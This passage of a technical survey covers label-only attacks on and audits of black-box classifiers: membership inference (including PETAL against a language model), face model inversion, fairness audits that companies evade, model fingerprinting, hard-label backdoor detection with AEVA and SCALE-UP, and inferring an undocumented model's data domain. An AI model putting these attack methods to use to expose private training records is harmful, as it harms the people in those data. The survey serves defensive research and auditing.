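Suppose the target keeps the correct label for 21 steps. If the shadow models average 15 steps with a standard deviation of 3, the target's result is higher than about 98% of the results expected for a non-member. If they average 20 steps with the same standard deviation, it is higher than only 63%, which is weak evidence of membership. Using one fixed direction also saves queries, because the attacker doesn't have to search for the shortest way across the boundary.

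The table shows detection rates for three CIFAR-10 networks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best earlier label-only attack | DHAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 75.6% | 0.34% | 1.56% |
| ResNet-56 | 98.7% | 66.2% | 0.18% | 2.58% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.6% | 66.7% | 0.18% | 2.93% |

DHAttack used 30 to 50 queries per image. It still misses about 97% of members, but its positive answers are much more reliable. At the rates measured on MobileNetV2, it would correctly flag 293 of 10,000 members and wrongly flag about 10 of 10,000 non-members. If only 1% of 100,000 candidates were members, it would find about 29 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Someone trying to prove that a company trained on their record would also need other evidence.

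These targets were also heavily overfitted. In a separate test on MobileNetV2, enlarging the target's training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images cut DHAttack's detection rate from 4.0% to 0.96%. The detection rates were 0.16% and 0.68% for two traffic-sign classifiers whose training accuracy was only 7 or 8 percentage points above their test accuracy. Well-trained classifiers seem to reveal little about most individual records, at least to the attacks Li and colleagues tried.

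Other work has focused on reducing the number of queries. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that needs one query per record, compared with about 6,000 for the leading earlier attacks. The attacker trains several substitute models and uses them to alter the record just enough that the target would probably change its label if the record was not in the training data. If the target still returns the original label, the attacker guesses that the record was a member of the training data.

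In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) instead extract a copy of the target classifier from its hard labels and run all the membership tests on the copy. With a million queries to a classifier of purchase records, the copy gave the same label as the target 96% of the time, and the attack's AUC was 0.865 on the copy and 0.873 on the target. With 10,000 queries, the copy's labels matched the target's only 59% of the time, and the AUC fell to 0.566. Testing one record directly on the target can take 10,000 queries, so a million queries would cover only 100 records, but any number can be tested on the copy. The paper defines members as records closer to the boundary than the threshold, which reverses the usual rule. This may be a slip in the write-up, since the team ran its tests with a standard software library.

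The approach also works on classifiers of graphs, which can represent molecules, for example. In *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Dai and Lu (2025) slightly altered the numbers attached to each graph and counted how often the label stayed the same. This let them infer whether a graph was in the training data with up to 82.5% accuracy.

Some services return an explanation with each label, which can spare the attacker the search for the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the result, such as a higher income on a loan application. The size of that change estimates the input's distance from the boundary. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) used such explanations in *XposedMIA* to test each record with a single query, with success rates of up to 0.95. The attacker needs about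 30 to 100 records whose membership is known to set the distance threshold. This attack is not strictly label-only, because it also uses the explanations. Providers may not be free to withhold them, since laws in the United States and the European Union require explanations for some automated decisions.

### When the "label" is generated text

In research on language models, "label-only" means that the attacker sees the generated text but not the model's probabilities. A sentence of text can contain far more information than a class label, so results from this research are weak evidence about classifiers.

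*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PETAL, which uses the text a model generates to estimate word probabilities that the attacker can't see. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares the next word it generates with the real one. If the passage continues with "sofa" and the model writes "couch", the model probably gave "sofa" a fairly high probability, because the words are close in meaning. The attacker uses a second, open model to get the formula for converting similarity into probability. After repeating this for every word, the attacker guesses that the passage was in the training data if its words were easy to predict overall.

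On Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, PETAL had an AUC of 0.64 and detected 4.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. An attack using the model's real probabilities had the same AUC and detected 6.2%. Attacks that reworded the passage and checked whether the output stayed similar did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51. He et al. attribute this partly to the fact that language models are typically trained on each passage only once or a few times, so they respond to members and non-members in almost the same way.

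Detecting whether a model was trained on text about a particular person may be easier than detecting whether it was trained on a particular passage. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, prompted language models with a few facts about a person and examined what else the models produced. Their best AUC was 0.97, though the method worked less well for organizations.

### Building a picture of a class

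Membership inference requires a candidate record. Model inversion tries to produce one, or at least an input that looks typical of a class. Li and Zhang use "model inversion" in an older sense, to mean filling in a missing attribute, such as a genetic marker, for a person about whom the attacker already knows other facts.

Most research on label-only inversion concerns face recognition, where each class is a person. Attackers train an image generator on public photographs of other people, then search among its codes, the lists of numbers it turns into images, for a face that the target classifier labels as the chosen person. They use a generator, as in data-free extraction, because searching directly among pixels would mostly produce noise that the classifier happens to label as that person.

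Kahla, Chen and colleagues introduced BREP-MI, the first model inversion attack to use only hard labels, in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022). It begins by generating random faces until the target classifier returns the chosen label. If the classifier recognizes 1,000 people and returns each label equally often, this takes about 1,000 queries on average. Many of the faces found this way will be close to the decision boundary and look little like the person.

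BREP-MI then moves away from the boundary. It tests random codes at a fixed distance R from the current one. If the classifier gives some of them a different label, BREP-MI moves the current code away from them and tests again. Once all the tested codes keep the label, it increases R and repeats, until it can find no larger sphere that lies inside the class.

Suppose a code has two numbers and the target returns the chosen label whenever the first number is positive. The attack is at (1, 0) with R = 2 and tests one code in each of four directions.

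| Direction | Code tested | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (3, 0) | chosen person |
| Up | (1, 2) | chosen person |
| Left | (−1, 0) | someone else |
| Down | (1, −2) | chosen person |

Only the step to the left changes the label, so BREP-MI moves right, farther into the class. It searches for an image whose label is hard to change, on the assumption that such images look more like the person, whereas HopSkipJump stays near the boundary.

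LOKT, from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), trains a generator and a substitute classifier together. Public photographs keep the generated faces realistic, and the target's labels are used to train the substitute to match faces to classes. The attacker can then run a stronger inversion attack that uses the substitute's gradients, instead of searching through the target's labels for each person. LOKT's success rate was more than 15 percentage points higher than BREP-MI's on every benchmark in the paper.

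Researchers usually score these attacks with a separate evaluation classifier, which they train on the private photographs. An attack succeeds if this classifier also labels the generated face as the chosen person. Using a second classifier guards against images that only exploit a quirk of the target, although the two classifiers may share some quirks because they share training data. A real attacker doesn't have the private photographs, so can't measure success this way.

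### What the attacker already has to know

These attacks usually assume that the attacker already knows a good deal about the target. For membership inference, Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the attacker always knows the input format and the names of the classes, because a service would otherwise be useless to its customers. This assumption fails for an undocumented classifier. If it returns "LABEL_1" for a scan, the attacker cannot run even the gap attack without knowing whether "LABEL_1" is correct. The attacker could still measure how much the scan can be altered before the label changes, but would need suitable data to judge whether that amount is large.

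Model inversion depends even more on knowing the data domain, because the generator determines what kind of image the attack can produce. Suppose an investigator uses a face generator on a classifier without knowing that it sorts chest X-rays. The classifier still returns a label for every face, so BREP-MI can move deep into a class's region and produce a clear, realistic face. The investigator could not tell from the labels that the face is unrelated to the class.

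Inversion is most informative when the domain is known and each class is one person or object. A good reconstruction for "LABEL_17" could then show an investigator who or what the label stands for. Inversion is less useful when a class stands for a general property. If the attack returns a smiling young woman with glasses, the label might mean "smiling", "young", "female" or "wears glasses", and the investigator cannot tell which from one picture. If the domain is unknown, the investigator has to identify it by other methods before choosing a generator.

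## What can an auditor measure with labels alone?

An auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats two groups of people often needs only its labels. Suppose a lender's classifier returns 1 to approve a loan and 0 to refuse it. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

gap = P(label 1 | group A) − P(label 1 | group B)

If the classifier approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the gap is 10 percentage points. To estimate it, the auditor submits n applicants from each group and subtracts one observed rate from the other. Getting within 3 points of the true gap with 95% confidence takes

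n = 1.96² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.03² ≈ 1,580

applicants per group, or 3,160 queries. A margin of 1 point would take nine times as many. An auditor who cannot guess the rates in advance should plan for 50% in both groups, the worst case, which takes about 2,130 applicants per group. Confidence scores would not change what the auditor is measuring, because the label decides who gets a loan.

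The calculation assumes that the auditor samples at random from each group's real applicants. Invented applicants, or a dataset from another country, could give a precise estimate of a gap that differs from the one among real applicants. The auditor must also know each applicant's group, and the classifier must treat the auditor's queries like anyone else's. Small groups require more sampling. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, the auditor has to sample about 15,800 people from all applicants to find 1,580 members of the group.

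The gap is easy to measure because it doesn't depend on which decisions were correct, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the groups differ in their ability to repay. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) relates it to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. A 10-point gap fails this rule when the rates are 30% and 20%, since 20/30 is 67%, but passes when they are 90% and 80%.

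An auditor can compare groups without seeing individual labels. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor learns only how their outcomes compare. With two groups, the average difference in outcomes is the same however the auditor pairs people, so the two people in a pair don't need to be similar.

### Choosing informative queries

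Random sampling doesn't use what the auditor knows about the classifier. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose credit score is above some cutoff, and also knows how credit scores are distributed in each group. The auditor can use bisection to find the cutoff among 100 possibilities in seven queries, then calculate the gap in approval rates between groups without more queries.

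Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other families of classifiers. Their auditor knows the family, such as linear classifiers, and the makeup of both groups. After each answer, the auditor keeps the set V of all classifiers in the family that fit the answers so far. If the largest and smallest gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap and the audit can stop. Otherwise, the auditor picks the input x that minimizes the number of further queries in the worst case:

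Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after x receives label y)

Cost is 0 once the audit can stop. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic strategy has a better worst case. They also prove that even approximating Cost is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, so they offer a randomized algorithm that is practical for some families and comes within logarithmic factors of the optimum.

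How many queries an auditor saves by choosing them depends on how complicated the classifier is. For linear classifiers with d inputs and Gaussian data in each group, the number of queries needed grows roughly as the smaller of d and 1/ε². For a margin of 3 points (ε = 0.03), 1/ε² is about 1,100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing queries would help a great deal with a 20-input loan model, but not with a linear classifier of 3,072-value images. Yan and Zhang also show that for sufficiently flexible families of classifiers, random sampling is in some cases close to the best possible.

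### If the company changes the model afterwards

Yan and Zhang had a second reason for choosing queries carefully. A company could pass an audit and then switch to a more profitable classifier that gives the same answers to the audit queries. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every classifier in the family that fits those answers has a gap within ε of the estimate. The stopping rule above guarantees this.

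A random sample doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of a group's approval rate if the classifier is flexible enough to keep its answers on the sample and give any answers elsewhere. Suppose group B has 2,000 members, and the auditor queries 1,000 of them and sees 200 approvals. The classifier could refuse all of the other 1,000 or approve them all, so the group's overall approval rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

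The guarantee only holds if the company stays within a known and fairly restricted family. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can produce any labeling of the data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. All that matters is how much of each group the auditor queries. If the auditor queries shares s_A and s_B of the two groups, the gaps still open to the company span a range of

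2 − (s_A + s_B)

Before the audit, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Querying 10% of each group only narrows the range to 1.8.

Godinot and colleagues also tested four kinds of model on three tabular datasets, with audits covering 10% of the records. On the two larger datasets, the company could change the gap only slightly with linear models. It could generally change the gap more with more flexible models, and with some of these on income data, the range was close to its maximum. The effect was much weaker on data about criminal reoffending, because none of the models could fit arbitrary labels well.

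This limits what one audit can certify about the future. The random sample still measures the gap on the day of the audit, and a second audit with new applicants would measure the new gap. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) also studies how far a company can manipulate its labels when the auditor sees only a limited number of them. It counts the people whose labels could widen the gap if changed. With 1,000 people in each group and approval rates of 30% and 20%, these are the 700 people refused in the favoured group and the 200 approved in the other.

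### If the company recognizes the auditor

A company can also change only the answers it gives the auditor, without changing its model. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which makes their queries easy to recognize. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam ads than they would have otherwise.

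Very few altered answers are enough. To bring a gap d down to a permitted gap ε, a company has to change at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of people the auditor queried from the smaller group. In the loan example, the company could halve the gap to 5 points by turning 79 of group B's refusals into approvals. That is 2.5% of the 3,160 answers. In a balanced audit of 400 people, two changed answers hide a gap of 1 point.

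A company can hide discrimination even when it has to explain its decisions. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote classifier to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives them another reason. The classifier's owner can automate this by making the discriminatory decision, building a second classifier that uses only permitted information and gives the same answer for that person, and then explaining the second classifier instead. The paper proves that a person with a single explanation cannot detect this. Someone who collects many explanations might find a contradiction, such as a refusal for "income below 30,000" when another applicant with the same income got a loan, but the paper finds that the chance of spotting one is low in practice.

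An auditor can also compare the classifier's answers with independent evidence. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has records with known correct labels and becomes suspicious if the classifier gets too many of them wrong. These records must be secret, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair.

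A company can cheat even when the auditor's records are secret, because honest classifiers make mistakes too. In tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities, the classifiers were wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of the audit data, and a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 records, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four tests, recognizing smiles, where honest classifiers make few mistakes. To fake the answers, they used ordinary techniques for making a classifier fairer, but applied them only to the auditor's queries.

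*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes hiding the queries instead:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The company labels all of them and commits to the labels cryptographically.
3. The auditor retrieves the labels of a random subset through private information retrieval, which prevents the company from learning which ones the auditor looked at.

The retrieval itself is cheap, at about 0.12 seconds per query from a one-gigabyte database. The audit also includes a few check inputs, or canaries, whose real answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using the public service. If the company changes a share s of all answers and cannot recognize the k canaries, it gets caught with probability

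1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

In the loan example, where s is 2.5%, an auditor would catch the company 40% of the time with 20 canaries and 72% of the time with 50. The table gives the paper's calculated chances of detection with 50 canaries for a company that wants to hide half of its gap.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
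| Criminal reoffending, by gender | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is least likely for hate speech because the gap is under 1 point and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data, so the company needs to change very few answers. Hiding the queries roughly doubles the share of changed answers in every row because the calculation assumes that the company, not knowing which labels the auditor will retrieve, removes the whole gap from the candidate set instead of half to be safe. A company willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer labels and would be harder to catch.

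The protocol also needs the company's cooperation. It doesn't prevent the company from labeling the candidates with one model and serving its customers with another, and an auditor can detect this only with the canaries.

### Identifying the model behind the labels

An auditor may want to know which model a service is running, perhaps to check that it is still the one that passed the audit. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) show in *FBI* that ordinary photographs are enough to identify the model. They collected 35 public ImageNet classifiers and made 1,046 variants, for example by removing some of the weights or compressing the input images.

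If the hidden model is one of these 1,081, the auditor can compare its answers with a table of every model's answers. The method picks each photograph to rule out as many candidates as possible, given the answers so far. It never needed more than five queries. So low a number is plausible because a label from 1,000 classes can carry almost 10 bits, and identifying one of 1,081 models takes just over 10. In practice, most photographs rule out few candidates because good classifiers agree on them, so the useful photographs are those that are hard to classify.

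If the hidden model is an unknown variant, its answers may not match any row of the table. Maho and colleagues then record whether each answer is right or wrong, and measure how closely this pattern follows that of a known model:

D = 1 − I / min(H₁, H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two patterns, and I is their mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 photographs right, with both right on 40 and both wrong on 40. Then H₁ and H₂ are 1 bit each, I is 0.28 bits, and D is 0.72. Two unrelated models would be both right on about 25 and both wrong on about 25, so D would be 1.

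About 160 queries were enough to confirm a correct guess about the original model 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With about 300 queries, the method identified the original among 30 candidates about 90% of the time and gave no answer in the remaining cases. Choosing photographs on which known models disagree raised the rate of correct confirmations with 100 queries from 79% to 95%.

If the service runs a documented public model with its original classes, the documentation also gives the meaning of its labels. But the method can only recognize models related to ones the auditor already has. It would not work for a classifier that a company trained from scratch, and it would work poorly on tasks so easy that every model labels nearly every input correctly.

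Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether a model has a certain property, rather than which model it is. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) studies which queries are best for this. The auditor compares a new model's replies with those of reference models, some with the property and some without. If a random query has probability ρ of carrying no information about the relevant difference, m random queries all miss it with probability ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.7, ten queries all miss it about 2.8% of the time. When models differ in r separate ways that all matter, the bound on this kind of failure becomes r·ρᵐ plus a term that shrinks as the auditor adds reference models.

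In one test, the auditor had to detect which of 120 language model setups could read a fictional company's restricted documents. Helm and colleagues used the reference models' replies to estimate which queries were informative. The error rate was close to zero with ten queries rated informative, but still above 10% with about 20 rated uninformative. These tests used whole text replies, so the numbers don't apply to hard labels. Two classifiers give the same label to most inputs, which would probably make ρ much higher.

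### Looking for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a classifier. A traffic-sign classifier might work normally but return "speed limit" for any sign with a small yellow square in the corner. Ordinary tests would miss this, because ordinary photographs don't contain the square.

*AEVA* (Junfeng Guo, Ang Li and Cong Liu, 2022) looks for backdoors using only hard labels. It starts from normal images and estimates which changes would push them into each class, using random steps much like those in HopSkipJump. These changes tend to be spread over many pixels in a clean classifier, but with a backdoor they often concentrate in a sharp peak, because the trigger offers a shortcut into the attacker's class. AEVA flags a class whose peak is extreme compared with those of the other classes. It detected several kinds of backdoor attack on standard image tasks.

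The signal should be weaker if the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, since the changes then have no small patch to concentrate in. Comparing classes works poorly for a two-class model, where neither class can stand out from a larger group. The method also does not transfer directly to text because it relies on small pixel changes.

Some later work checks individual inputs instead of the whole model. *SCALE-UP*, a 2023 paper by Junfeng Guo and colleagues, multiplies an image's pixel values by increasing amounts and records whether the label changes. Images containing a trigger tend to keep their label through larger increases than normal images do. The method also needs only labels, and it could protect a service's users by checking images as they arrive. It is less useful to an auditor who has never seen an image with the trigger.

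### Is outside testing enough?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to submit queries. Results from a chosen set of inputs may not generalize to others. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's parts separately, and learns little about why a failure happened or how to fix it. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and examine the model's internal calculations. With training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, they would know where to look. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect the developer's secrets during such audits.

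Their paper covers AI systems in general, including ones that return long texts, but the argument is stronger for classifiers that return a single label. Rare failures are the clearest example. If 3,000 random queries turn up no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This gives no reassurance about a backdoor, because its trigger may never appear in a random sample. Godinot and colleagues also conclude, from their work on flexible models, that regulators should get more than black-box access.

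An auditor can sometimes prove from labels alone that a field affected a decision, even if the company denies it. Suppose the auditor submits the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and the decision changes. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the sex field must have affected that decision. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the classifier ignores sex, because the field might still affect decisions about other applicants, and the classifier may infer sex from other fields.

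Outside tests also cover the service people use, including any filters or business rules the company applies on top of the model. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts is harder to recognize than one who sends a formal request.

An auditor who has the weights still needs such tests, because a company could hand over one model and run another. The auditor can run the same inputs through the supplied model and the public service. If the two disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference.

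## How can the subject of an undocumented image classifier be found?

Many of these attacks and audits start from the target's data domain, which an investigator who doesn't know it must find through queries. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024), in *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access*, call this problem "ill-posed". Their example is a model that detects glasses on human faces but could give the same answer for pictures of cats. Both sets fit the label, so the investigator needs another reason to prefer the faces. Researchers therefore look for images that get the label consistently, belong to a recognizable kind of thing, and vary as much as possible.

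### Searching a collection of labeled images

The corpus search that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023 tries images from a large collection that people have already sorted into categories. The team used ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are the leaves of a tree, so that "airliner" and "warplane" are close together and both are far from "hammerhead shark". To investigate label i, the method takes four steps:

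1. Submit images from every category, including versions with added noise, shifts, rotations or a changed perspective. Score each category by the share of these images that get label i.
2. Keep the categories that score above a threshold, and count the steps between each pair in the tree.
3. Group categories that are close together, and choose the group with the highest score.
4. Within that group, keep only the images that got label i.

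As in voting, images that resemble the training data should usually keep their label when they change slightly.

The steps are a shortcut for finding the selection of images ω that maximizes

α · L(ω) + (1 − α) · S(ω)

L is the share of the selected images, including altered versions, that get label i. S is the average closeness of the selected images' categories, where closeness is 1 divided by the number of steps between two categories. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between L and S.

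For the "airplane" class of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the top five categories were airliner (0.94), wing (0.92), warplane (0.84), hammerhead shark (0.74) and alp (0.60). The shark probably scored well because it is a smooth grey shape against a blue background. Suppose the first three categories are two steps from one another and ten steps from the shark, and α is 0.5. The first three have an average share of 0.90 and a closeness of 0.5, so the objective is 0.70. Adding the shark lowers the average share to 0.86 and the closeness to 0.3, so the objective falls to 0.58. The actual search left out the shark and returned "airliner, wing, warplane".

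The investigator wants a broad selection, but neither part of the objective rewards one. How general the answer is depends mainly on a setting that controls how easily neighbouring groups merge.

The tests used 50 images per category, which makes 50,000 queries before any altered versions. Each answer counts towards whichever label comes back, so a classifier with more classes doesn't need more queries. But 50 images give only a rough score. Warplane scored 42 images and hammerhead shark 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

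Even when the right category is in the collection, it may not rank first. In a test on a classifier of ten ImageNet categories, the correct category ranked first for only six classes, and a similar animal ranked first for each of the other four. The top two for "grey whale" were dugong (0.94) and tiger shark (0.90). The classifier's training did not require it to distinguish whales from dugongs, so it could give both the same label. The CIFAR-10 classifier produced a worse mismatch. Its best match for "truck" was "entertainment center" (0.96), ahead of "forklift" (0.90). Zhang and colleagues think the rectangular shape is the likely reason.

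### Two models from Hugging Face

Zhang and colleagues also tried corpus search on two models whose Hugging Face pages had no description. One had 1,000 classes, and for 991 of them the search converged on a single ImageNet category. The numbering of the classes also matched ImageNet's. When the team treated the model as an ImageNet classifier, it was 69.5% accurate on the test images and 99.5% accurate on the training images. The 30-point gap is strong evidence that the model had trained on those images, for the same reason that the gap attack works. This was an easy case, though, because many practitioners would have guessed ImageNet from the number of classes alone.

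The other model had three classes, and the search matched all of them to "plant", with scores of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.72. The scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of the same images, and each presumably refers to a different selection of plant pictures. ImageNet's "plant" branch contained only two categories, yellow lady's slipper and daisy, and most of the pictures showed both flowers and leaves. The team submitted one dataset of flowers and another of leaves to find out which mattered. The flowers averaged 0.36 and the leaves 0.83. The highest-scoring leaf, at 0.90, came from *Cercis chinensis*, a tree in the bean family, so the team suggested that the model classified leaves resembling bean leaves.

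The model's file name contained the word "beans", which the team did not give to the algorithm. They later found a second copy of the model, uploaded by the same developer, with an example input. People made the decisive choices in this investigation by looking at the plant pictures and picking the next two datasets. The result identifies only the model's subject, not how the three labels differ, which a user would need to know.

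Corpus search returns "not found" when nothing in the collection resembles the target's data. ImageNet, for example, has no X-rays. Zhang and colleagues suggested filling such gaps with artificial images, and made X-rays and leaves with Stable Diffusion to show that this was feasible. A developer could also plant decoys to mislead the search.

### Generating images from descriptions

Three of the four researchers then built a method around this idea. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024), in *Domain Bridge*, search through written descriptions instead of a fixed collection:

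1. Start with a broad description, such as "bird", or with a list of many, such as the names of ImageNet's categories.
2. Generate several images from each description with Stable Diffusion and submit them to the target.
3. Keep the images that get label i, and have an image-captioning program describe them.
4. Shorten these descriptions and merge similar ones with the help of a language model, GPT-4.
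5. Generate new images from the new descriptions and repeat, dropping any description that does no better than the one it came from.

If no image gets the label at first, GPT-4 adds details to the description, such as "parrot, tropical". The search stops when the results no longer improve or after a set number of rounds.

Many descriptions may produce nothing but images with the right label, and some of them will be far too narrow. The method therefore chooses the final description by its score on

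V(e) = Prₛ[f(Dec(e; s)) = i] − λ · Eₛ[cos(Enc(Dec(e; s)), e)]

Here f is the target, and e is the description converted into a list of numbers by CLIP, a model that gives similar numbers to texts and images with similar meanings. Dec is the image generator, s is the random seed that makes each image different, and Enc uses CLIP to convert an image back into numbers. The first term, relevance, is the label consistency, which is the share of images generated for a label that the target assigns to that label. The second term measures how closely the images resemble the description on average, with a maximum of 1, and the constant λ sets its weight. A general description such as "parrot" should produce varied images, each with details that the description doesn't mention, so the similarity should be lower.

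With invented numbers and λ = 0.5, a search for a label that means "parrot" might end with these candidates.

| Description | Relevance | Average similarity | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| parrot | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| green parrot on a branch | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

"Parrot" scores highest even though a few of its images get another label. One weakness of the second term is that similarity also falls when the generator fails to draw what is described, so a bad drawing can raise the score as if it were a general one.

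On the CIFAR-10 classifier, Domain Bridge found the right subject for all ten classes within two rounds. Some descriptions, such as "bird sitting on a branch" and "deer standing in a field", contained needless detail.

The difference from corpus search was much larger on a classifier trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Domain Bridge identified 360 of the 365 classes and corpus search 159. For "airplane cabin", Domain Bridge returned "row of seats in an airplane", while corpus search returned "cinema, movie theater". ImageNet mostly contains objects and animals, so for many scenes corpus search had no correct category to find. Domain Bridge gave the same answers whether it started from ImageNet's category names or from the single word "place". It needed up to eight rounds with the names and at most two with "place", so a rough idea of the subject makes the search faster.

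Zhang and colleagues decided by hand whether each description matched the class name, without stating a rule for what counts as a match. Someone who knows the answer is "alcove" may be quick to accept "room with arch frame". Automatic comparison also has problems. In the corpus search experiments, a standard measure of word similarity scored "automobile" at only 0.39 against a group that included "convertible", "sports car" and "minivan". A less subjective test is to copy the classifier using images of the inferred classes, which the team did for both methods.

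The generator makes Domain Bridge slow. According to the team's 2024 conference slides, corpus search took about 39 seconds and the generative method took 150 minutes on an A100 GPU. Using corpus search to choose the starting point cut the generative method's time to 50 minutes with similar accuracy.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

Domain Bridge did less well on facial attributes than on scenes and objects, which are easier to name and draw. The classifier it was tested on had 40 facial attributes and was trained on photographs of celebrities. Domain Bridge detected that every class involved portraits, and returned "person, glasses" for eyeglasses and "person, smiling" for smiling. For seven attributes, including double chin and rosy cheeks, it returned only "man", "woman" or "person". It returned "man, beard" for both goatees and sideburns. For "big nose" it returned "man, sims 4",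 probably because characters in the video game *The Sims 4* often have exaggerated features.

The result for "no beard" was "man, tie and shirt". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on clothing, and cite this as an example of a flaw the method can expose. But the generator might draw most men in ties without beards, in which case the classifier could be judging the face correctly. The team did blame the generator when "black hair" came out as "woman, black hair". An investigator could test which explanation is right by submitting pictures of bearded men in ties. If the classifier still returned "no beard", it would be relying on something other than the beard, and the tie would be a good candidate.

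The team also tested three Hugging Face models whose classes they knew. For a classifier that separates shoes by brand, the method found the subject and the brand behind each label. For a classifier of 100 foods, it identified 97, including "deviled eggs" and "Greek salad". It missed French onion soup, hot and sour soup, and miso soup, probably because the captioning program listed the ingredients instead of naming the dish.

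The third model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Domain Bridge described both of its classes as black and white chest X-rays showing ribs, so it found the subject but could not tell the sick patients from the healthy ones. Stable Diffusion may not draw the signs of pneumonia accurately, and a general captioning program may not mention them. The method can only find distinctions that the generator can draw and the captioning program can describe, and the important distinctions in medical images are often too subtle.

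### What scores add to the search

Gu and Chen's *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack* (2023), which they describe as the first study of this problem, uses the target classifier's confidence scores. They train an image generator on each candidate dataset, then continue training a copy of it with feedback from those scores. If the dataset resembles the target's own data, the feedback should change the generator only slightly, so they rank the datasets by the size of the change. This method ranks only whole datasets and takes millions of queries.

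Gu and Chen's next method, in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack* (2023), searches a tree of categories, as corpus search does, but learns to sample some categories more often than others. It starts with random images from the whole tree. When the target's scores for an image favour some classes clearly enough, the attack becomes more likely to draw from that image's category and its branch. When the scores are spread almost evenly, it becomes less likely to. The scores are clear enough if their entropy, divided by its maximum of log₂ m for m classes, is at most 0.83. This ratio is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same score.

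The attack took 40 to 50 rounds of 1,000 images, about a hundredth as many queries as the earlier method. The tests favoured the attack, because the team trained the target models on classes from the same seven datasets used to build the tree. They removed those exact classes from the tree but left related ones, such as the other handwritten digits. The attack fails if the tree contains nothing like the target's classes. An extended version of the paper, *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy* (Gu, He and Chen, 2023), concludes that removing all names and descriptions from a service is not enough to hide its subject.

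Gu and Chen suggest that an attacker who sees only labels could build substitute scores from repeated queries. At 100 queries per image, their 40,000 to 50,000 images would take 4 to 5 million queries.

Kahana and colleagues start from a concept, such as "dog", and look for a classifier that recognizes it. They submit the same 4,000 photographs to every model and record each output's scores. Then they use CLIP to calculate how well each photograph fits the word "dog", and look for an output whose scores follow a similar pattern. The top result was right 43.8% of the time for ImageNet concepts, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. It was right 34.0% of the time for models downloaded from Hugging Face. Labels alone would provide very little to compare, because each class of a 1,000-class model would be the answer for an average of four of the 4,000 photographs.

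### UNBOX

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to improve a description step by step. Like Domain Bridge, it turns descriptions into images and submits them to the target, but it also uses the probability that the target gives the class under investigation, even when another class scores higher.

The search begins with "a picture of a random object". At step t, UNBOX generates one image and gets a probability s_t. It compares this with a running average of earlier probabilities, s̄, and with a goal, τ:

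trend = s_t − s̄

intensity = max(0, τ − s_t)

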